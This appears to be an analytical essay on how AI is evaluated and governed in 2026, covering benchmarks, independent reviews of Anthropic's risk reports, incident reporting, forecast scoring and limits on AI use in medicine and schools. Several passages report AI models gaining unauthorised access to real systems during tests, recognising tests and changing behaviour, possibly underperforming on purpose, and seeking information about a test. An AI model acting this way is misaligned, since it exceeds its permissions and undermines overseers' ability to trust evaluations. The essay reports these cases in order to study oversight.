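Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, so someone using only the index to choose between them would have had no reason to prefer either.

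In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Automatically graded benchmarks seldom detect such faults. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so Epoch could not have left the grading to them. But hand grading is slow and reflects what one organisation values, so a law firm, for example, would have to repeat the exercise with its own tasks.

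A model can be useful even if it falls short of a good employee. Two Claude models, for example, analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. A report that takes one hour to correct is also worth having if writing it from scratch takes five, but evaluators can only learn this by timing the work as well as grading it.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Naam cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which show it handling much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

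One way to measure AI is to test it where people will use it. An essay from Epoch AI proposes testing AI on tasks that people do regularly and repeating the tests as models change. A nurse advice line could keep records of 300 past calls with known outcomes and test every new version of its AI system on them. It could then have some nurses handle practice calls with the system and others without it, because nurses may make poor decisions even when the system is accurate.

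Old calls are an incomplete test because the advice line mostly learns the outcome for callers it sent to a doctor, and hears little about those it told to stay at home. A system could therefore pass while repeating the line's past mistakes about callers who were told to stay at home. To catch these mistakes, someone would have to ring a sample of those callers a week after their call.

### What an outside evaluator can establish

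Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. One danger it covers is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic judged this risk to be low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of the report's misalignment assessment in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's assessment of the risk as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. This reason will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version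 also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review found gaps in Anthropic's argument, but it could not establish whether the models were safe. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Still, when companies have a veto, the public cannot tell whether the reviews it sees are typical.

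In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they assess. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let METR assess them, joining Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

Evaluators with more access can produce sharper findings. In November, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after seeing extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An evaluator can also improve a company's reasoning without having any power over its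 products. In May, METR reviewed the same section of an earlier risk report and found the conclusion inadequately supported. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

### Reporting incidents

Evaluators find some problems before release, but a society learns about many others only when somebody admits that something went wrong. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported such a case from its own testing. It had deliberately given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. The institute no longer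 gives models internet access by default in such tests.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation gained unauthorised access to real systems. An AI agent had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that staff noticed the omission only while assembling files for METR. Those files contained a fourth incident, from January.

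The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but with only four known incidents to find, a search that misses 30% of such cases would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the systems connected to the internet. That shared source is the best argument for reporting incidents beyond the company concerned, because any other customer of the partner would want to check its own tests.

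Companies have reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes, so a reporting system has to make it safe to admit them. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. AI developers have no close equivalent of a pilot's licence, but an engineer who could be fired might value similar protection. A rise in reports can mean either that more is going wrong or that people have become more candid, so the number of reports is a poor measure of safety.

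### Scoring past predictions

Governments plan schools and laws around what they expect AI to do, but they rarely check later whether they were right. Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure was $100 billion in July.

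Todd also scored his own forecasting. He had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

The verdict depends on which forecasts one scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions. By August it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold claims by famous people are more likely to be too bold, so this result is compatible with Todd's.

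It also matters whether a forecast is about AI's capabilities or its economic effects. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that those who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but the predicted upheaval in growth and jobs has not appeared. A ministry that learned from Todd to expect faster progress could still be wrong about how soon AI would replace its staff.

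A forecast that gives a probability is easy to score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time.

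Even good scoring supports only modest conclusions here, because Todd's forecasts all cover the same 18 months and depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. A forecaster who underestimated progress in mathematics probably underestimated revenue for the same reason, so dozens of misses may be little more than one piece of evidence. For a government, the main benefit of scoring forecasts is probably that it has to write down in advance what it expects and by when, and so finds out sooner if a plan rests on a mistake.

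### How measurement goes wrong

A test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a test that counts how often a model refuses questions about suicide. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score but fails people in a crisis who need support or a helpline number. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests. It adds that single-question tests miss attempts to extract harmful information gradually, because a model that handles the first message well may reveal it by the fifth.

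Answer keys contain errors too, so a model may lose marks for being right. *HLE-Verified* (2026) examines Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of very hard questions. Earlier research on other benchmarks had found that such errors can change the ranking of models, so people who compare models by their scores on this one are assuming that its errors are few and evenly spread.

A measure also tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to raise their scores, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A developer whose sales depend on a benchmark will be tempted to train for that benchmark. The model itself can also game the test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more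 often than researchers realise, and that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI reported a case in which models became so focused on solving a security test that they tried to get information about the test itself.

More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they can also be more dangerous. The UK institute's exercise was realistic enough to include the internet, so the model could affect real people. A tester has to give up some realism for safety, and then report how much the result depends on that choice.

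The developer usually owns the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. This is much better than removing evidence without saying so, because readers know how much they are taking on trust.

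Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The concern about rivals has some force, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous. A second evaluator could read the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agreed.

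### Measuring a society's maturity

Several organisations already rank countries by how ready they are for AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments on factors such as having a national AI strategy, the quality of their telecommunications and the strength of their technology sector. These indices are popular because they cover most of the world and use existing data.

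They mainly measure what a country has, and Floridi's objection to counting fibre-optic connections applies to much of this. The country that follows its AI doctor without testing it could rank near the top, since it would have fast networks, skilled engineers and probably an AI strategy. Readiness is still worth measuring, because a country without reliable electricity needs to fix that more urgently than it needs to improve how well its citizens judge chatbots.

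Surveys of trust measure people's attitudes toward AI, but nobody can tell from the answers alone which level of trust is mature. Researchers would have to compare the answers with the quality of the systems people use, which varies by task.

Observing which AI outputs people accept and reject comes closest to measuring whether they trust AI too much or too little, and the two reliance ratios make the result easy to state. But it is hard to generalize from a laboratory to a country. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Such results are weak evidence of how a country's nurses or tax officials behave at work. They also don't measure institutions, so a population could score well even if its government hid every test result.

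The indicators proposed below cover the parts of the working definition of maturity: checking, acting on the findings and letting people dispute them. Each would apply to one task at a time, such as deciding benefit claims.

| Indicator | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of systems in use whose current version has passed an independent test on local cases | Shows whether anyone checks before people rely on the output | Counts a careless test the same as a good one, and misses tools that staff use unofficially |
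| Share of planted wrong outputs that staff reject, and of right ones they accept | Observes reliance at work | Covers only tasks with known answers, and staff may be more careful when they expect a test |
| Typical time from a reported error to its correction | Shows whether findings change anything | Improves if an office closes difficult reports unread |
| Share of wrong decisions that people contest and get changed | Shows whether a right to appeal works in practice | Requires a costly recheck of cases nobody contested |
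| Uses of AI that an institution turned down or withdrew, with its reasons | Shows whether refusal was a real option | Can reward proposing bad projects in order to reject them |

Airports already measure something like the second indicator. Software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and then tells the screener that the weapon was fake. An AI system in an office could similarly plant wrong recommendations, provided that it corrected them before anyone acted on them. A hundred planted errors would be enough to estimate the share a team catches to within about ten percentage points, which is accurate enough to distinguish a team that catches most errors from one that catches few.

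The fourth indicator differs from the figure offices usually publish, which is the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose a welfare office makes 10,000 decisions with AI, 20 people appeal and 15 of them win. The 75% success rate looks alarming, but the office would have looked excellent if it had rejected all 20 appeals. Now suppose an independent panel rechecks 500 decisions at random and finds 10 wrong. This suggests about 200 wrong decisions in total, of which appeals corrected 15, or 7.5%. The office's main problem is then that roughly 185 people who received wrong decisions did not appeal, perhaps because they never learned that a machine was involved.

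Averaging the five indicators into one score would let a country make up for having no working appeals by correcting software quickly, which does not help someone wrongly refused a benefit. Ranking countries by that score would also give every government a reason to choose easy tests. Comparing an office with its own results from the previous year avoids some of these problems, as long as the people who choose the planted errors and the cases to recheck do not work for the office.

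## Setting limits on what AI may do and decide

A test can show that a system wrongly rejects 2% of benefit claims, but not whether 2% is low enough to let it decide claims alone. Somebody has to set a limit and give a reason for it. The usual reasons are that a mistake would do irreversible harm, that victims would have no redress, that people would lose a skill they need, or that people should make some decisions themselves even if a machine would decide better. These reasons do not all support the same kind of limit.

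### Bans, reserved tasks, widening permission and pauses

An outright ban suits uses of AI that hardly anyone would defend, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent. If a society instead reserves a task for people, someone still has to do the work. A court that forbids its judges to draft rulings with AI will probably issue them more slowly, so people with cases before it will wait longer.

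A regulator can also expand what an AI system may do as evidence builds up, much as a learner driver practises beside an instructor before driving alone. The system starts by doing a little under close supervision, which the regulator relaxes if the results are good. This kind of limit depends most on measurement, because a regulator relying on weak evidence will let a bad system through.

A pause stops a process until someone has checked something. It can last seconds, as when an agent asks its user to confirm a payment, or months. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. It proposes requiring all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would depend largely on perplexity,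 a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first would require that people can still monitor the model. Experiments on chatbot users suggest that extra time does little by itself, and this is probably true of companies too. A pause needs a condition for ending it, and preferably someone other than the developer to judge whether the developer has met it.

### The ban on nudification apps

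Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, calls such images sexual violence and cites the risk of lasting psychological harm. A victim may get one copy deleted but can't know who else has saved it, and compensation is a poor remedy even if she finds out who made the image.

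The rules differ for suppliers and users of a system. A supplier breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the supplier has no reasonable safeguards against them. A company whose app will undress anyone on request therefore cannot defend itself by saying it advertised the app for fashion. A company with good filters is in a better position if someone gets round them, provided it then corrects the problem. An organisation that uses a system breaks the ban only if its purpose in using it is to make such images. The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures or clothing try-on apps that expose nothing, and developers may still build models that are technically capable of making the banned images.

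Neither irreversible harm nor a lack of redress would justify a ban by itself. Surgery is also irreversible, and banning AI that finds tumours could lead to deaths, just as a bad diagnosis can. Institutions can often provide redress where it is missing, so its absence is more often a reason to set conditions on the AI's use than to ban it. For example, a welfare office might let AI decide claims only once rejected applicants can have a person review their cases. The nudification ban is easier to defend because the forbidden use has almost no benefit and people who consent can still have such images made.

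Enforcing the ban will be harder. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), people can complain to the authorities or go to court. On the first day, the European Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services, which makes sense because an app store is easier to find than an anonymous developer. But the Commission's guidelines were still a draft, open for comment until January 2027, so companies could not be sure which safeguards would count as adequate. People can also run freely downloadable models at home, where authorities are unlikely to see them.

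### Letting an AI prescribe acne cream

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces with an app and fill in their medical history, and the system then scores the acne, picks one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

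Utah normally requires a licensed person to prescribe, but set that law aside for the pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust a rule for a particular AI product only for a limited, supervised period and only together with the agency that regulates the industry.

| Patients | Who issues the prescription | What a physician does |
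|---|---|---|
| First 100 | The AI, once a physician approves | Reviews every prescription beforehand |
| Next 400 | The AI | Reviews prescriptions afterwards |
| All later patients | The AI | Checks a sample |

Reports differ on the last stage. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay describes a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

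These numbers are small. A system that seriously harmed 3% of patients would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of harming none of the first 100. By the same reasoning, 500 patients without serious harm would rule out rates above about 0.6%. That is reasonable evidence for creams whose most common side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but poor evidence for a drug that could kill. The other restrictions therefore matter as much as the stages. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne, leaves out all oral drugs, and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

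An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, is harder to justify on such numbers. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that a renewal often requires someone to judge whether a patient's condition has changed or a new drug interacts with the old one. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients.

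Utah seems to have learned from this dispute. Nolla met the licensing board before it got permission, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, still opposes AI practising medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards expected of doctors. Refusing the pilot would have had drawbacks too. A visit to a dermatologist typically costs 150 to 300 dollars, while the app costs about 5 dollars a month, plus the medicine. Nolla puts the average wait for a visit in Utah at 61 days.

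### What should narrow the permission again

The stages depend on how many patients the system has treated, so a mediocre system can reach patient 501 just as a good one can. HealthDay reports that two other companies in Utah's programme need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This arrangement is better, provided the regulators know what evidence to look for.

Nolla has to report how often its system agrees with the reviewing physicians, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* says the rate was more than 96% in the company's internal tests. Agreement is an imperfect measure because two creams may suit the same patient equally well, and a physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve it too readily. For some patients, physicians should choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. The state should also measure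 how often two physicians agree with each other. If two physicians agree only 90% of the time, the 96% figure is more likely to reflect physicians deferring to the AI than the AI's skill.

The following rules for stopping or reversing the pilot are a proposal. Some events should stop new prescriptions at once. For example, if a pregnant patient receives a drug that the exclusions should have kept from her, the state should find out why the safeguard failed before anyone else gets a prescription. Late reporting should also count heavily against the pilot. Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours, and if it hides one, the state has little reason to trust its other figures.

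A rise in ordinary errors should send the pilot back one stage. Suppose physicians changed 4% of prescriptions in the first stage. If they later want to change ten or more in a random sample of 100, chance is an unlikely explanation, because at a 4% rate this would happen in fewer than one in a hundred such samples. Reviewers should also check more prescriptions for small groups, such as patients with dark skin, than a random sample would include. A substantially new version of the AI should start again with full review.

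The state also has to learn about harm that doesn't show up in a prescription. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients check in weekly and that the company sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. Patients who stop using the app may never report anything, so someone independent should call a few of them.

Redress is also unclear. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. A patient who has a bad reaction will know whom to complain about, but that clinician may have first seen the prescription a week after it was issued, or may never have seen it.

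### Skills that people stop practising

Limiting AI use can also protect people's skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it.

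The study cannot establish the obvious explanation, that the doctors had come to depend on the AI, because it was observational and compared two periods in which the patients or working conditions may have differed. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations in the data rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. In the later period, the doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Since AI usually raises detection, something besides a loss of skill had probably changed.

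If the loss of skill was real, the usual remedy of having doctors work without AI now and then may not prevent it, because these doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations unaided. Larger studies should assign some doctors to work without AI throughout, and test everyone's unaided skill at intervals.

Losing a skill is a reason to limit AI only if people still need the skill, either because the machine sometimes fails or because they have to check its work. Few people regret that clerks have become slower at long division. Doctors will need to be able to find adenomas unaided as long as the software can break down or miss some, but a hospital could meet that need by having some doctors keep up the skill instead of keeping AI away from all of them.

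The argument is stronger for children, who do not yet have the skills. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, in effect reserving schoolwork for the pupils themselves.

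The Stanford review supports stopping AI from doing pupils' work for them, but it doesn't support stopping AI from explaining the work or giving pupils practice. A ban on all these uses therefore probably gives up something useful. But a teacher with 30 pupils can't easily tell one use from another, so a cruder rule may work better in practice. Neither district controls what happens at home, where a pupil can still have a chatbot write an essay.

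New York's age limit at least reflects a plausible guess that younger children have more to lose. A moratorium is temporary, so Los Angeles should decide in advance what would end it. The district could let some randomly chosen classes use an AI tutor that explains but does not write for students, then test all the classes without AI. If the tutored classes did better, the district could allow the tutor in other schools.

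### Decisions that should perhaps stay human

Irreversible harm, redress and skill are reasons to limit AI that might no longer apply if machines or institutions improved. Some people would still reserve certain decisions for humans, and in November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued about this in public.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Mills cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, including one from February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said there were many cases where people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI head, Alexandr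 Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both supported human control.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. His reply, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, distinguishes governing a society from completing a task. He argued that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, even if autocracy did make better or faster decisions, as its defenders have always claimed. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. His view is mixed on tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would consider limits where AI builds its own successors without adequate supervision, where automation destroys jobs faster than people can adapt, and where people simply prefer to do something themselves.

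Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, writes that Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Whatever Amodei believes, his distinction is useful but leaves out the hardest cases, such as deciding a benefit claim, which is a routine task for the office but an act of government for the claimant.

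Pope Leo XIV would limit AI's role according to what is at stake. On 30 October 2026, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. His concern is that someone must answer for such decisions, and a more accurate machine would not remove it. But oversight is a weaker requirement than having people make the decisions. An official who approves 300 AI recommendations a day oversees them in some sense, so the Pope's principle needs institutions that ensure oversight is more than nominal. He seems to agree, since he said that many of the ethical principles are already known but the institutions to apply them are missing.

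People who favour delegating to AI have a serious argument, which Mills reports they often illustrate with self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers kill 3,000 people a year in some country and AI drivers would kill 600. Reserving driving for people would then mean 2,400 more deaths a year, including those of pedestrians who had no interest in preserving human driving. Anyone who wants that limit has to explain what justifies those deaths. Delegating a decision also need not mean giving up one's own judgement, because choosing a better judge is a use of judgement. Voters already leave interest rates to central banks, and patients leave operations to surgeons. Human officials can also be biased, tired and hard to hold to account.

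This argument works for driving because people agree on what a better result is, can measure it, and can take the cars off the road if they prove dangerous. Many government decisions don't meet those conditions. An AI might predict more accurately than a judge whether a prisoner will offend again, but no measurement can settle how much risk justifies another year in prison. The AI could supply the prediction, and a person who has to give reasons could decide whether to add the year. If that person decides worse than the AI would have, some people will suffer, and a society that reserves such decisions for humans should find out how many.

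Taking power back may also get harder with time. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, imagines firms whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people. If human managers only slow a firm down, competition gives them a reason to hand their decisions to AI, and people may lose control of the economy without anyone deciding that they should. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of a New York Times essay, Ezra Klein makes the loss of control explicit by asking Americans to imagine a button that would make them richer than ever but permanently give another power the lead.

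Critics say that defenders of human control don't explain why it is valuable or how to keep it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that Ball never explains what makes human decision-making valuable. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that AI companies have no stable plan for keeping control, and that the only alternative no worse than handing control to AI is not to build superintelligence. That may be right about superintelligence, but a welfare office choosing software today has more options. One good reason to value human decision-making is that people can argue with the humans who govern them and remove them from office. This is a reason to keep lawmaking, punishment and war under human authority, but not to have a person make every minor decision, such as approving an acne cream.

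### Revising a limit without eroding it

Limits have to change as AI does. A rule that was sensible when a system failed one patient in ten may be harmful when it fails one in ten thousand. But companies that want to expand will keep asking regulators to loosen limits a little further. Nolla, for example, is exploring birth control prescriptions, and its medical adviser hopes to treat patients as young as 13.

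Any change to a limit on AI should address the reason the limit was set. If a city keeps AI out of benefit decisions because applicants cannot appeal, it has reason to relax the rule once appeals work, but not just because the system gets faster. When a limit rests on principle, as with prison sentences, no accuracy test can justify changing it. That requires a political decision that the people affected can later reverse.

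The EU's Digital Omnibus banned nudification apps because they had spread since the AI Act passed. The Act requires its prohibitions to be kept under review to catch such developments. The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy, so organisations now only have to take measures that support their staff's literacy. Lawmakers cited the burden on firms, especially small ones. That burden is real, but it does not show that staff have become better at judging AI.

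Putting an expiry date on a permission helps because those who want to keep it must argue for it again. Utah's acne pilot lapses after a year unless the state renews it, which it can do for up to two more years. But if a ban has an expiry date, the protection disappears unless someone acts. It is safer to give permissions an end date and bans a review date.

Someone should also review all the changes together. Ball warns that a series of wise decisions can still lead people somewhere they did not want to go. If an office hands one small task to AI each month, always with good test results, after three years its staff may no longer be able to decide a case unaided. Once a year, the office could list the decisions its staff still make themselves and ask whether they could take back the others.

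Competition also makes limits harder to keep. OpenAI describes its September pause as costly because it did not know whether other companies were working to comparable standards. The company has an interest in rules that bind its rivals, but the problem is real, and individual hospitals and school districts face a milder form of it. A shared rule makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage for everyone it covers.

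Finally, a limit can weaken even if its wording stays the same. If a physician who used to spend five minutes reviewing each prescription now spends ten seconds, the physician still formally complies with Utah's rule for the first 100 patients. The state could detect this by recording how long reviews take and how often physicians change something, and by planting a few errors to test them, as airports do with their screeners.

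## The arguments for and against making maturity a goal of AI governance

Keeping a limit on AI effective takes reviewers, testers and people to answer appeals, and a government could spend that money on something else. It could, for example, press developers to build better systems and leave everyone's habits alone. The argument for making maturity a goal of policy needs four premises:

1. Accepting bad machine outputs and rejecting good ones both do serious harm.
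2. Better systems alone will not remove these errors, because they also arise from social arrangements, such as how an office organises its work.
3. Policy can improve those arrangements.
4. Doing so is worth the effort that would otherwise go to rival goals.

Someone could accept the first three claims and still reject the conclusion, because the last claim depends on what else the same money and attention could achieve.

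### Harm from accepting, harm from rejecting

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts who could revise their estimates between rounds, lists over-reliance among the risks of AI. One respondent wrote that because generative AI is nearly accurate, people gradually lose their suspicion and end up trusting it with everything, although it can still make very large errors.

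The harm from rejecting AI gets less attention, but recent evidence from medicine suggests this harm could be large. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) is the company's public account of the study. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system was right in 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right in 36.1%. In 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

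The system was right and the physicians were wrong in at least 47 of every 100 hard cases, while the reverse was true in at most 17. A physician who refused on principle to consult such a system would therefore give up the right diagnosis in about half of these cases or more.

A simulated patient answers from a written record, whereas a real one may be frightened, forget a symptom or lie about drinking. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or medical teams usually handle cases this hard, and the comparison included neither. The journal's cases also include no healthy people, and the emergency patients had all been admitted to hospital. The results therefore can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none, which could lead to needless surgery. They also don't show how often a physician who consulted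 the system would follow it when it was right.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients who agree will use the system alongside their normal treatment. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The study will involve real patients instead of simulated ones, but finding out whether anyone gets better sooner will take further research.

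A sceptic can object that the harm from rejecting AI is so far hypothetical. Over-reliance has led to fines and to court filings with invented citations, while no patient was harmed because a physician in Microsoft's study worked without AI. But if a doctor gets a diagnosis wrong without consulting an AI that would have been right, the records show an ordinary misdiagnosis, and nobody investigates what the AI would have said. The harm could also be serious even if the system helped far less in real hospitals than in the simulation. With only a tenth of the minimum advantage, consulting it would still correct almost five diagnoses in every 100 hard cases.

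Physicians may not need a special system to get much of this benefit. UA.News reports that GPT-5, now an old model, scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a short instruction and none of MAI-DxO's coordination. The estimated cost was 8,400 dollars per case, about 3,000 dollars more than with the coordination.

### Whether the two harms are symmetrical

Trusting AI too much and trusting it too little are equally bad only if following a wrong output loses as much as following a right one gains, though the advice to avoid both makes them sound equally bad. If following an output, compared with ignoring it, gains G when the output is right and loses L when it is wrong, then following it is better on average when the chance that it is right exceeds L ÷ (L + G).

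Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to stop taking a heart medicine. If the advice is right, she gets rid of some mild dizziness, and if it is wrong, she could die. If she counts the loss as 99 times the gain, she should be 99% sure the advice is right before she follows it. If the chatbot instead suggests a blood test for a treatable cancer, a wrong suggestion wastes a morning and a right one may save her life. If she counts that gain as 99 times the loss, a 1% chance that the suggestion is right is enough.

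Counting errors doesn't settle which kind is worse either. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly solved a task alone, accepted an AI's answer, or checked the answer first. Over-reliance scored higher than under-reliance whether the AI was good or poor and whether the tasks were easy or hard (0.280 versus 0.056 with a poor AI and hard tasks, for example). But the two scores are in different units, because the first weights each accepted answer by how wrong it was, while the second counts how often people worked alone when the AI would have done better.

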